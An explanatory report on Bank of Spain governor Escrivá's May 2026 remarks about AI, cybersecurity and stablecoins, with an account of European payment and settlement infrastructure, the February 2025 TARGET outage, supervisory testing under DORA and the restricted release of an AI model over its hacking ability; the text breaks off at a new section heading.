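# José Luis Escrivá's May 2026 remarks on AI, financial infrastructure and stablecoins

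## What Escrivá said in Roda de Bará

On 9 May 2026 José Luis Escrivá, governor of the Bank of Spain, gave the closing speech at a two-day meeting of central bankers and economists in Roda de Bará, a seaside town in the province of Tarragona. Two of his claims drew wider attention. He said that recent developments in artificial intelligence (AI) "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity". Financial infrastructure means the shared systems that clear, settle and record payments and securities trades. He also said that private stablecoins cannot anchor the monetary system, and that new technologies need central banks as "ultimate guarantors". The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that central banks own, republished the text as Escrivá (2026), *Capital flows, exchange rates, and geopolitics*.

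Escrivá has been governor of the Bank of Spain since September 2024, and was Spain's minister for digital transformation immediately before that. As governor, he sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) with the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the other euro-area central banks. The Council collectively sets interest rates for the euro area and takes the other main decisions of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks), including those on the payment systems it operates. Governors speaking at conferences give their own views, which may differ from their colleagues', so Escrivá's remark on AI reflects the view of one of more than two dozen members and did not commit the ECB to anything.

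A stablecoin is a digital token that a private company issues with the promise of a fixed value against a currency, usually one US dollar. Commonly, a buyer pays the company a dollar for a token. The company puts the dollar into a reserve, typically of bank deposits and short-term government debt, and promises to pay a dollar to whoever returns the token. Until then, holders can transfer the token to one another on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

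Central bank money is what the central bank owes, namely banknotes and the balances that commercial banks hold with it. Most of what people call money is what commercial banks owe their customers, such as the balance in a current account. When customers of different banks pay each other, the banks settle the difference from their balances at the central bank. Central bankers call central bank money an anchor because issuers of other kinds of money promise to convert them into it, directly or through another kind of money.

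### The forum

The Bank of Spain hosted the meeting, called the LatAm Economic Forum, on its own premises on 8 and 9 May, and hopes it will be the first in a series. The theme was "Capital Flows, Exchange Rates, and Geopolitics". According to the bank's press release (Banco de España, 2026), participants included governors and deputy governors from 20 central banks and supervisory authorities, senior figures from six multilateral and economic organisations, and researchers from ten academic institutions. Among them were the central bank governors of Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. The forum also included the 120th meeting of governors of the Center for Latin American Monetary Studies, the region's association of central banks, whose governing board Escrivá chairs.

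Spain has a clear interest in the region. Banco de España staff wrote in a blog post about the forum that the region holds about a quarter of Spanish banks' total assets and that in 2025 it supplied half the earnings of the two main Spanish banks operating there.

The agenda had four panels: tariffs and geoeconomics, exchange rates and monetary policy, the management of capital flows, and a last one that combined tariffs, exchange rates and monetary policy. *1st LatAm Economic Forum* (Machado, 2026), a circular with links to the presentations, lists each talk. Among the speakers, Matteo Maggiori of Stanford discussed geoeconomic pressure, and Agustín Carstens, a former head of the BIS, discussed the risks of finance outside the banks. No panel or talk on the list has AI or cybersecurity in its title, but Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had opened the forum the day before with a keynote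 on stablecoins. In *Almost 90% of stablecoins are controlled by Tether and Circle* (2026), the local outlet apd.cat highlighted her warning against promoting euro stablecoins as an answer to the dollar's reach.

A closing speech at such an event is meant to draw together two days of discussion, and Escrivá presented most of his points as lessons from it. Panels had covered geoeconomics and a keynote had covered stablecoins, but as far as the programme shows, no panel or keynote had covered the subject of his sentence on AI.

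### The order of the speech

Escrivá began by saying that a new geoeconomic order and new technology beneath money, payments and finance are changing the world in which central banks work. He spent about a third of the speech on geoeconomics, meaning states' use of trade and financial ties to pressure each other.

Escrivá argued that governments imposing such measures often seem to assume that everyone else will absorb the initial blow and otherwise carry on as before. But trade with the country imposing them weakens, trade among other regions can pick up, and agreements that had stalled for years start to move. A measure's long-run effect may therefore be very different from its immediate one, and may even defeat its purpose. He added that tariffs act first through financial markets. They change the value of existing assets and debts, and as investors move their capital, exchange rates and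 asset prices shift too.

Then came the argument about choke points, the nodes in a network of trade or finance that others find hard to go around. Geoeconomic pressure depends on these, Escrivá said, more than on tariffs as such, and its effectiveness "scales with" two things: how far one party controls the node, and how hard it is for everybody else to find a substitute. He gave no formula, but a product captures the idea. If *c* stands for the degree of control and *d* for the difficulty of substitution, then

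pressure ∝ *c* × *d*,

and the pressure disappears when either term does. Complete control of something that buyers can replace next week is useless as a threat. So is a sliver of the supply of something irreplaceable, if the rest is in friendly hands. Where both terms are high, interdependence becomes a vulnerability and globalisation a channel for coercion. A country under threat could in principle work on either term. Escrivá put the weight on the second: the relevant choke points lie in finance, technology, platforms and critical inputs, and the strategic question about each is how easily one can replace it. He named no country, company or system.

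Escrivá then turned to technology. His one sentence on AI, twenty words in a speech of about 1,200, opens with "For example" and illustrates his preceding remark that an unprecedented wave of technological change is also bringing new risks. He did not name an AI model or an attack, identify any system as weak, or propose a review, test or deadline. The "us" in the sentence is ambiguous. Before an audience of governors it most naturally means central banks, but one sentence earlier "our economies" plainly meant everybody's. Immediately after the AI sentence, he moved on to payments and endorsed Lagarde's view that innovation can go ahead while the core functions of money and settlement stay with central banks.

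Escrivá's remark was brief, but "force" is a strong verb for a central banker, which suggests he meant it. The sentence shows the direction of his concern but very little else, and it doesn't explain what a reassessment would involve.

Escrivá presented trust as the link between geoeconomics and technology, and called it one of the most valuable public goods that central banks provide in uncertain times. In geoeconomics, this trust takes the form of credibility. When people believe that a central bank will keep inflation under control, a geopolitical shock moves the exchange rate less and in a more orderly way, less of the movement passes into prices, and the damage to financing conditions is easier to manage. In technology, trust takes the form of a guarantee. Escrivá said that central banks need to adopt the new technologies, which in turn need to rely on central banks.

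The stablecoin argument follows directly and takes two sentences. Expanded, it is that an anchor has to hold in a crisis, when people rely on it most. A stablecoin holds its value as long as its holders are confident in what backs it. That confidence is "contingent" on circumstances, and a crisis may destroy it, so a stablecoin cannot serve as an anchor.

Nothing in the chain requires an issuer to be careless or dishonest. Escrivá said that stablecoins cannot anchor the system "by their nature", so his claim is about the kind of instrument. A claim that general needs figures and cases, and he offered none, though a closing speech is hardly the place for them. He added that "no private instrument can substitute" what central banks provide. That would also apply to ordinary bank deposits, which he did not discuss. He also did not say what a guarantor of new technologies would guarantee. It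 could be the tokens, the firms that issue them, or only the final settlement of payments in central bank money, and these are very different commitments.

Escrivá left implicit that trust also connects the two claims to each other, but the link is easy to infer. A central bank's promise reaches banks and the public through payment systems, so if an attacker stops those systems, payments may not arrive even if the promise is sound. On this reading, AI threatens the delivery of central bank money, while stablecoins compete with central bank money for the role of anchor. He came closer to saying so six weeks later in Madrid.

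The last part of the speech, more than a quarter of it, applied the same idea to Latin America. Escrivá said the region has slowly built trust over the past two decades. Its central banks have gained credibility, inflation targeting has matured, and flexible exchange rates have absorbed shocks. But he warned against complacency. Many current shocks hit supply, raising prices while lowering output, and a central bank cannot stabilise both at once. Growth in the region remains modest. Capital flows increasingly run through firms other than banks, and possibly through "faster, more opaque digital channels", which makes sudden reversals more likely. He may have had stablecoins in mind, though he did not name them. He concluded that macroeconomic stability is necessary but not sufficient, and that the region's prospects depend on technology, diversification and long-term investment, which in turn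 depend on institutions and predictable rules.

The BIS and the Bank of Spain describe Escrivá's speech differently. The BIS catalogue lists it under a single topic, "Fintech", and gives the delivery date as 11 May, two days after the actual date. The Bank of Spain's blog post on the forum summarizes his remarks as a message about Latin American resilience, the danger of complacency and closer cooperation between institutions. It mentions stablecoins only as Lagarde's subject and does not mention AI.

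### The reports

News coverage reversed these proportions. Bloomberg News reported the remarks, and the trade publication PYMNTS relayed its report in *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026). Most readers now connect the AI sentence with fears of a new era of cyberattacks, a context that Bloomberg added. Those fears followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The speech does not mention Mythos or Anthropic.

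Bloomberg's inference is still a good one, because no other event of that spring fits "recent developments" so well. Five days after the speech, the Bank of Spain published its half-yearly financial stability report, in which it named Mythos and asked for wider access to protective AI models, according to Reuters' *Bank of Spain calls for access to advanced AI tools* (2026). Escrivá had presumably read the report, since his staff were finishing it when he spoke. But journalists supplied the link to Mythos, and later events made it likely, so it should not go into a quotation.

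PYMNTS also reported a concern that having so little access to Mythos puts financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage. This fits Escrivá's account of choke points well, because one company controlled the model and banks elsewhere could not readily obtain an equivalent. He did not make this connection himself, though it would have linked the geoeconomic and technological halves of his speech through a concrete example.

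PYMNTS opened its article by saying that Escrivá wants bankers to test their infrastructure for AI-related threats. He may well want that, but he doesn't ask bankers to do anything in the published text. The article also included stablecoins among the new risks in his sentence about technological change, but his only example there was AI. He mentioned stablecoins later, in the part about trust. The headline called him "ECB Governor", a position that does not exist.

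Saying that Escrivá called for a review is a fair paraphrase of "force us to reassess", but the speech gives no basis for reporting that the ECB had decided on a review or begun one. Briefs' *The ECB Wants A Finance Infrastructure Review. AI Is Why* (2026) attributed the view of one Council member to the whole institution. Career Ahead Online's *ECB's Escrivá Says AI Risks Prompt Finance Infrastructure Review* went further and stated, under a Frankfurt dateline, that the ECB "is reassessing" its infrastructure.

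The other paraphrase appears in *Central Banks Urged to Assess Financial Infrastructure Amid AI Developments* (2026), an item labelled "AI Summary", which refers to central banks' "need to defend their role" as ultimate guarantor against the risks of stablecoins. This changes Escrivá's meaning more than the first paraphrase does. He said that technologies need to rely on central banks, which is a claim about what makes new forms of finance safe. "Defend their role" describes an institution protecting its territory. A critic could reasonably argue that his claim amounts to the same thing, but he did not put it that way.

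The direct quotations that PYMNTS reproduced match the published text almost word for word, apart from contractions such as "it's" for "it is", which suggests that Escrivá kept close to his script. Each of the looser versions also has an obvious source in a sentence he published, so a lost remark isn't needed to explain them. He may still have said more than the text contains, either during the speech or to reporters afterwards.

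### Before and after

Neither claim was new to him. In February 2025, more than a year before Mythos, Escrivá presented slides titled *Challenges for Central Banks in the Digital Era* at a conference in Mexico. Among the tasks in payments, he listed protecting market infrastructures and other systemically important services from "potential new threats with AI, quantum computing" and closer interconnection. The slides also call for preserving central bank money as a public good and describe public access to it in digital form as critical for trust. By May 2026, he was describing what he had called potential threats as recent developments.

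His case against stablecoins changed more. The slides mention them once, as a possible substitute for bank deposits that could worsen liquidity risk. That concern is about stablecoins succeeding and drawing money out of banks, whereas in Roda de Bará he was concerned that they would fail. Both concerns could be valid, and each problem may make the other worse, but they need separate evidence.

Escrivá had also discussed AI in Barcelona on 6 March 2026, when he opened DELTA, the Bank of Spain's laboratory for applied technology. *Inauguration of the Applied Technology Laboratory and Experimentation Department* (2026) treats AI mainly as a tool that can improve a central bank's economic analysis, supervision and public services, provided that the bank proceeds responsibly. Security appears as a single word in a list of six concerns. Two months later, it was the only aspect of AI he discussed.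 The restriction of Mythos came between the two speeches, which is a further reason to think that Bloomberg had the context right.

Escrivá extended the AI claim in a speech to Spain's three banking associations in Madrid on 19 June. Most of that speech, *Discurso de apertura* (2026), deals with simpler regulation and the completion of Europe's banking union. Near the end, he named three areas in which a strong banking sector should stay watchful: lending standards, the property market and technology. He said that AI, dependence on technology suppliers and growing cyber threats are changing the nature of operational risk, and that supervisors and banks cannot deal with this one institution at a time. Many of the threats are systemic, he said, because they affect infrastructure, technology supply chains and "mecanismos de confianza" (mechanisms of trust) that the whole system shares.

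That gives a reason that was missing from the May sentence. If banks depend on the same systems and suppliers, a flaw in one of these is a problem for every bank, and a bank that secures only its own systems remains exposed. Escrivá concluded that banks should keep competing for customers but cooperate on cybersecurity, responsible AI and operational resilience, by which he meant the capacity to keep critical services running through a disruption. The Bank of Spain wanted to take part as a partner as well as a supervisor. He still set out no programme or timetable, and he did not say which shared systems worried him.

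Escrivá's Madrid speech also argues for central bank money, but it does not criticise stablecoins or use the word. He presented the digital euro, the Eurosystem's project for an electronic form of central bank money that the public could use, as a way to keep that money working as an anchor of trust in a digital economy. He also backed the Eurosystem's work on letting markets settle tokenised assets (securities and other claims in the form of digital tokens) in central bank money. This suggests a narrower reading of "ultimate guarantors", in which the central bank provides the money that new systems settle in and private firms build on it, but the central bank does not necessarily stand behind every token.

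His later remarks in the press were mostly about monetary policy. In July, as investingLive's *ECB's Escriva* (2026) reported, he discussed the Middle East and the limits of what the ECB can do about geopolitical events. In September he talked about interest rates. On 18 November the Bank of Spain posted a notice of his appearance at the Singapore Fintech Festival (2026), where he had also spoken the year before. Its title, "The Next Chapter in Financial Innovation", is too broad to show whether he returned to either claim.

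## Which systems make up financial infrastructure and what makes them robust

When central bankers speak of financial infrastructure, as Escrivá did, they usually mean payment systems, clearing houses, securities depositories, securities settlement systems, and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives contracts. Banco de España's *Market infrastructure oversight* lists the same systems.

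### A rent payment

Suppose a tenant in Valencia sends €800 to a landlord with an account at another bank. The tenant's bank checks the balance and deducts the €800. The landlord's bank then needs to receive the money and, by a different route, a message identifying whom to credit.

An ordinary transfer goes through the SNCE, Spain's national electronic clearing system. The company Iberpay manages the system, and the participating banks own it. Clearing means working out what the banks owe each other. If customers of the tenant's bank send €50 million to the landlord's bank and €47 million comes back, only €3 million has to move. The SNCE handled nearly 3.3 billion transactions in 2025, worth about €3 trillion, according to Banco de España's *Oversight and supervision of market infrastructures*.

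The €3 million moves in T2, the Eurosystem's system for large payments. T2 debits one bank's account at the central bank and credits the other's. This step, called settlement, is final. If the tenant's bank collapsed an hour later, the landlord's bank would keep the money, because it would hold central bank money instead of a claim on the tenant's bank. Spain's official gazette, Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), lists Iberpay among the participants in TARGET-Banco de España, which is the Spanish component of TARGET, according to Banco de España's *Payment systems in Spain*.

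T2 can also settle payments without netting. Banks send it large or urgent payments one at a time, and it settles each in full as soon as the sender has the funds. A bank that runs short during the day can borrow from its central bank without interest if it has pledged collateral. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, T2 settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth a total of €1.9 trillion. At that rate, it settles the equivalent of the euro area's yearly output in about eight working days. The average payment was €4.5 million but the median was only €6,770, so T2 also handles many small payments.

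If the tenant chooses an instant transfer, the money has to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. Instant transfers overtook ordinary ones in Spain in 2025. TIPS, another of the TARGET services, settles instant transfers in central bank money around the clock, either between accounts that banks hold there or through the accounts of other clearing systems. It settled 2.7 million euro payments a day on average in 2025, more than six times as many as T2, but their total value was about a thousandth of T2's. TIPS still depends on T2, which does not run around the clock, because banks fund their TIPS accounts from it.

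Banks reach all of these systems over messaging networks. The best known is Swift, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member institutions. Swift carries instructions and holds no money, but a bank cut off from its network may be unable to make payments even while T2 is working. The ECB has planned changes to T2 that would give critical participants a second way to connect if their network provider fails.

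### A share purchase

Now the tenant buys shares on the Madrid stock exchange. The trade fixes only the price and quantity. The shares and cash change hands two business days later. The European Commission has proposed cutting this to one day from 11 October 2027.

Either side could fail in the meantime. The clearing house, BME Clearing, deals with that risk by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If the original buyer goes bankrupt, the seller still has a contract with the clearing house. BME Clearing holds resources to cover such a default, mainly as cash at the Bank of Spain.

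The shares are entries in the books of Iberclear, Spain's central securities depository. On settlement day, a platform called TARGET2-Securities (T2S) moves the shares and the cash together, so that neither side can hand over its part and receive nothing. T2S settled an average of 922,533 transactions a day in 2025, worth €1.1 trillion. It serves 24 depositories, according to a Reuters report in Metrobank's *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. If a buyer is short of cash, T2S can automatically arrange central bank credit, often using the securities being bought as collateral. This credit funded about 13% of what buyers paid for securities on the platform.

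Like the rent payment, the share purchase therefore ends in accounts at the central bank. About €304 billion flows from T2 into T2S every day to pay for securities. As Banco de España's *The role of central banks* points out, problems in settling securities directly affect payment systems. Problems in T2 can also disrupt securities settlement, because a buyer whose cash is stuck there may be unable to pay.

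| System | What it does | Who runs it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2, TIPS, T2S | Settle large payments, instant payments and securities trades | Eurosystem | Eurosystem, led by the ECB |
| ECMS | Manages the collateral that banks pledge to central banks | Eurosystem | Eurosystem |
| SNCE | Clears transfers, direct debits and cheques in Spain | Iberpay | Bank of Spain |
| SNCT | Clears most Spanish card payments | Sistema de Tarjetas y Medios de Pago | Bank of Spain |
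| BME Clearing | Stands between buyers and sellers | BME, the stock exchange group | Bank of Spain and the CNMV, the securities regulator |
| Iberclear | Keeps the register of securities | BME | Bank of Spain and the CNMV |
| Swift | Carries messages between institutions | A cooperative of its members | National Bank of Belgium, with other central banks |

### What the Bank of Spain does

The Bank of Spain helps operate part of this infrastructure. It runs the Spanish component of TARGET, where banks in Spain hold their accounts, and provides the shared technical platforms together with the central banks of Germany, France and Italy. The *TARGET services* entry in its register of personal data covers people who work on the "development, management, coordination and day to day running" of the systems.

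The Bank of Spain also oversees systems that others run. Oversight means monitoring a system, assessing it against common standards and pressing for changes. The Bank finished two assessments of the SNCE in 2025, one of them on its ability to cope with cyberattacks. It concluded that the system works properly but gave Iberpay several recommendations on risk management. The first full assessment of the card-clearing system is under way in 2026 after a reorganisation of the company delayed it. The Bank also monitors firms further along the payment chain, such as the payment service Bizum and the card processor Redsys. It has surveyed the cyber defences of Spanish infrastructures every two years since 2017 as part of a Eurosystem exercise.

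Supervision is a separate task with stronger legal powers. The Bank of Spain supervises Iberpay as a company and reviews its rules. A 2023 decree extended the Bank's powers, including the power to impose penalties, to how payment system operators and their suppliers manage technology risk.

The Eurosystem is in an awkward position with TARGET because it owns the systems, writes many of the requirements and judges whether the systems meet them. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed TARGET after a string of outages in 2020, and an external auditor checks T2S every year. But unlike a private clearing house, TARGET is overseen mostly by an authority with a stake in its reputation.

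For the Bank of Spain, "our financial infrastructure" could mean the systems it runs, the systems it oversees, or both. Escrivá and his colleagues could order a reassessment of the systems the bank runs themselves, but they would have to work through Iberpay, BME and other companies to reassess those it oversees.

### Four kinds of strength

Robustness, in the strict sense, is the ability to take a shock and keep working. Operational resilience is broader because it also covers recovery. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, includes recovery in its definition of operational resilience as the "ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption". Cybersecurity means keeping attackers out. Financial soundness means having enough capital to absorb losses and enough liquidity, in cash or assets that sell quickly, to make payments when they are due.

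People often confuse robustness with resilience, and Escrivá may have used "robustness" loosely, to cover recovery as well. His predecessor as governor, Hernández de Cos, was more careful in *El ciberriesgo y sus implicaciones para la estabilidad financiera* (2024). He argued that firms have to assume an attack will eventually succeed, whatever they spend on prevention, and that they therefore need resilience as well as cybersecurity. In his example, attackers encrypt all of a bank's critical systems, and the bank's survival depends more on whether it has the technical means to restore them than on its capital.

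Capital still helps, since a solvent bank can pay for repairs and is a better candidate for a central bank loan while its systems are down. But Hernández de Cos thought banks could often get more protection from what he called technological capital, meaning software, equipment and specialists. One of his examples was Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme in which banks store encrypted copies of their essential data in an agreed format, away from their own systems. If a bank loses its systems, a separate recovery platform can process the copy.

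The 2023 attack on the New York arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) closely resembled his example. ICBC was the largest bank in the world by assets, and nobody doubted that it could pay. Attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government debt. Elderson (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board and vice-chair of its banking supervision arm, recalled in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* that the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

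ICBC's finances were sound, but its cybersecurity failed and its systems were not robust. Its operational resilience is harder to judge, because sending trades across the city by courier was crude but let the firm keep settling its obligations. That workaround would not scale to a system like T2, which settles more than 400,000 payments a day.

In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, though no attack had taken place. Elderson noted that the disruption reached firms in many sectors, including finance. The affected banks had become less robust through a product they bought for protection. The software had deep access to each computer and updated itself on all of them at nearly the same time, which helps against new attacks but can do great harm when an update is faulty.

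### The TARGET outage of February 2025

On 27 February 2025 a component failed in the storage system used by T2 and T2S, and its backup failed at the same time. The manufacturer had never seen this happen. The Eurosystem has a second site for emergencies, but the operators first suspected a database fault and delayed switching sites while they ran checks. The delay was defensible, because restarting with corrupted balances could have been worse than restarting late. Services resumed after 18:00 and the business day closed at midnight.

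Official documents differ on how long the systems were down. The ECB's annual report gives about 10 hours for T2 and 8 for T2S, as does the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's banking, insurance and securities regulators. Slides by an ECB official, *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026), give 8 hours for T2 and 10 for T2S. Körner's figures are almost certainly right, because both systems came back in the evening and ESMA, the securities regulator, put the start of the trouble at 08:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2.

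The ECB opened an emergency channel for the most critical payments. Staff sent a few dozen through it by hand, according to a Reuters account in TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Some people in Greece and Austria received their wages or pensions late. TIPS had about an hour of partial disruption. Because T2 and T2S were both down, banks also struggled to pledge collateral, one of their usual ways to raise cash in an emergency.

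The number and value of failed securities settlements rose sharply. ESMA found that the missing cash and securities also disrupted the international depositories that day and the next, so trades failed even in currencies that T2S does not settle. The depository group Clearstream moved the deadline for exchanging securities against payment from 16:00 to 22:00, according to its client notice *T2S* (2025).

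Later deadlines help only to a limited extent. Körner reported a survey that asked T2 and T2S participants how late they could keep their own systems running without significant effort. More than half could manage until at least 22:00, but only 36 of the 107 who replied gave a time after midnight or said they had no limit. A closing time like that of 27 February would therefore strain about two-thirds of them.

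Robustness failed because the component and its backup failed together, although no attacker was involved and no bank was short of capital. Recovery eventually worked but was slow, and a wrong diagnosis caused much of the delay. A review afterwards set out 20 actions on monitoring, continuity, decision-making and communication, and the Eurosystem had carried out most of them by the end of 2025. Körner (2026) told banks in *Operational matters* that the Eurosystem had scheduled a six-hour trial of the emergency channel with real payments for 11 March 2026, and that critical participants had to take part.

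TARGET has had other disruptions, and the known causes are mundane. In October 2020 its predecessor could not provide full service for around 11 hours, and the ECB said the incident was not a cyberattack, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone’s RTGS system suffers major outage*. In November 2025 programmers changed the format of a log to make it easier to read. The change used so much processing power that T2's deadline for payments between banks was delayed by 90 minutes. A software update caused two short outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*.

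Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities classed 51% of them as system failures and only 10% as cybersecurity incidents, though an incident could count as more than one type. In a third of the cybersecurity incidents, attackers flooded a service with traffic, and in nearly as many they stole or altered data. Most incidents were small: 32% affected no transactions and 26% affected fewer than 1,000, while 30 incidents affected more than a million.

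The authorities take the low share of cyber incidents as a sign that defences work. They may be right, but the share would also be low if capable attackers had been scarce or had gone elsewhere. The figure can't be compared with earlier years, when banks reported a growing number of attacks to the ECB, because the reporting thresholds changed in 2025. The count also includes the TARGET outage many times, because each firm affected by an event files its own report. All of the data describe the year before Mythos, so although they give a fair picture of what usually broke, they are a weak guide to what a better-equipped attacker could break.

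### Twenty banks and one provider

Twenty-nine percent of the 2025 incidents began with a failure at another company. These failures matter more because banks share suppliers.

Take 20 banks, each with a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, and suppose that one bank's outage has no bearing on another's. The chance that exactly *k* of them are down on the same day is

C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*),

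where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of 20. Adding up the results for five or more banks gives about 1.4 in a million. That is one day in roughly 2,000 years. Now let all 20 banks rely on a single provider that also has a 1% chance of an outage. All 20 go down together on one day in a hundred.

Each bank has the same 1% risk in both cases, and an average of 0.2 banks are down each day. A supervisor examining the banks one at a time would find no difference between the two systems. This supports Escrivá's remark in Madrid that supervisors and banks cannot deal with such threats one institution at a time.

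There is still a good case for sharing a provider. With 20 separate systems, at least one bank is down on 18% of days, against 1% with the shared provider. A specialist may also be much more reliable than anything a small bank could build. If the provider is down on only 0.1% of days, each bank is down a tenth as often as it was alone. But all 20 still go down together once in a thousand days, which is about 730 times as often as five or more went down together when their systems were separate. Whether sharing is better depends on how much worse it is to lose every bank at once. Shoppers can use a card from another bank and banks can lend to each other when only one is down, but not when all of them are.

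Real banks fall between the two cases because they share some suppliers and keep some backups. The authorities mention cloud computing most often. Hernández de Cos called some cloud companies single points of failure, and Tuominen (2025), in *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats*, warned that banks have handed a few such companies some critical functions that are "difficult or impossible to replace". Small banks in the same group often use the same supplier for their core systems, and the European Supervisory Authorities found that one failure at such a supplier can produce dozens of incident reports. Banks that use the same software face a similar risk even when no single company runs it for all of them.

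T2 is the clearest example of a shared provider. At the end of 2025, it had 951 direct participants, and 69 other systems used it to settle, including 31 retail payment systems and 14 clearing houses. In Escrivá's terms, it is hard to substitute, though euro-area banks at least have a friendly operator in the Eurosystem.

Financial systems also share dependencies outside finance, such as electricity. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. The major banks' data centres kept running on generators, and the Bank of Spain judged that payment systems had proved highly resilient. But many customers still could not pay. Card terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection, branches closed, and people could not reach banking apps that were working normally.

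### How authorities tested robustness before Mythos

The main international standards are the *Principles for financial market infrastructures*, which committees of central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012. Under these standards, an infrastructure's plans should allow it to resume critical technology within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of the day even in extreme circumstances. The ECB has turned the principles into a binding regulation for the most important payment systems, and a lighter framework applies to smaller ones such as the SNCE.

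T2 and T2S missed the two-hour goal by a wide margin in February 2025, although they did close the day by midnight. T2 still met the ECB's separate target for availability over the year, with 99.8% in 2025 against a target of 99.7%. T2 runs for 22.5 hours on about 255 days a year, so the target allows roughly 17 hours of downtime, enough for two outages as long as the one in February. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to how long the worst outage lasted, which is what matters to someone waiting for a pension.

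The main law for financial firms is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Firms must manage their technology risks, including those from suppliers, test their systems, and report serious incidents. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one on the cause within a month after that. DORA also encourages firms to share information about threats, and it gives the European Supervisory Authorities oversight of the technology companies they designate as critical for finance.

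That last power at least partly addresses the problem of the 20 banks. Before DORA, supervisors could press a bank about its cloud contract but had no common EU framework for examining the cloud company. Now one of the three authorities leads oversight of each critical provider, and the examination team includes staff from the ECB and other bodies. Oversight does not create alternative providers, however, so it does not make a bank's existing supplier easier to replace.

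DORA's reporting duties cover banks, clearing houses, depositories and trading venues, but not central banks or the operators of payment systems. TARGET therefore falls under the ECB's regulation. In Spain, the 2023 decree partly fills this gap for private operators. In 2025, the Bank of Spain was still developing tools to measure how well they meet DORA's requirements.

Threat-led penetration testing is the most realistic test that DORA provides for. Specialists study which attackers are most likely to target a firm and how they work. Hired hackers then use the same methods to try to break into the firm's live systems. Unlike a questionnaire, the test shows whether staff notice the intrusion and how they react. Only certain firms have to take part, normally every three years. Because the test is modelled on known attackers, it can quickly become outdated if their abilities change, as the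 arrival of Mythos suggested they might.

The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test examined how banks would respond to and recover from a successful cyberattack. In the scenario, all preventive measures failed and the attack severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The test ran from January to July and covered 109 banks (ECB, 2024). All of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents showing how they would activate their crisis plans, inform customers and authorities, identify the affected services and keep operating during repairs. A sample of 28 banks also had to carry out an actual recovery of their systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them on site.

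The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but that "areas for improvement remain". It told them to prepare for a wider range of scenarios, meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on critical suppliers and estimate losses better. Tuominen later added that many banks lacked good plans for communicating with customers in a crisis. The ECB gave each bank its results privately and published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 28 recovered quickly or how serious the gaps were. The results did not affect the ECB's guidance on how much capital each bank should hold, which makes sense if more capital would not help a bank restore its systems.

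The scenario starts from a successful attack and does not depend on how the attackers got in, so it remains relevant when AI makes getting in easier. However, 81 of the 109 banks provided evidence only on paper. The scenario damaged each bank's own databases, so it did not test an outage at a supplier that many banks share, or in TARGET. It also covered recovery from only one attack, and supervisors learned little about how a bank would handle several in quick succession.

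The test seems to have changed what banks do. Their spending on cybersecurity rose by 45% on average, with the largest increases at banks that had been spending too little, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), which misdates the test to April 2026. The number of weaknesses that banks have fixed is a better measure of safety than their spending. Elderson said in June 2026 that they had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings, which left more than a quarter open nearly two years after the test ended and two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos.

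## What AI changed in finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about a month before Escrivá spoke. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company limited access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their products before equally capable models spread. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for limited release.

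Within a day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026). The head of JPMorganChase, the only bank among the partners Anthropic had named, could not attend.

The following week, officials at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were also alarmed. They could not yet tell how large an advance Mythos was, according to *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. The apparent urgency of Bessent's meeting had made people outside the United States more nervous. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".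 Lagarde thought the model could be "really bad" in the wrong hands.

When Escrivá spoke of "recent developments" in May, the main public evidence about Mythos consisted of Anthropic's own report, a first test by a British government institute and an encouraging account from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Much better evidence appeared in the following months.

The case for reassessing financial infrastructure holds only if AI models find software flaws and turn them into working attacks faster than people did, developers and users cannot repair the flaws at the same pace, and financial firms run the affected software. Specialists call a flaw that an attacker could use a vulnerability, a working way of using it an exploit, and the software change that removes it a patch.

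### Finding flaws

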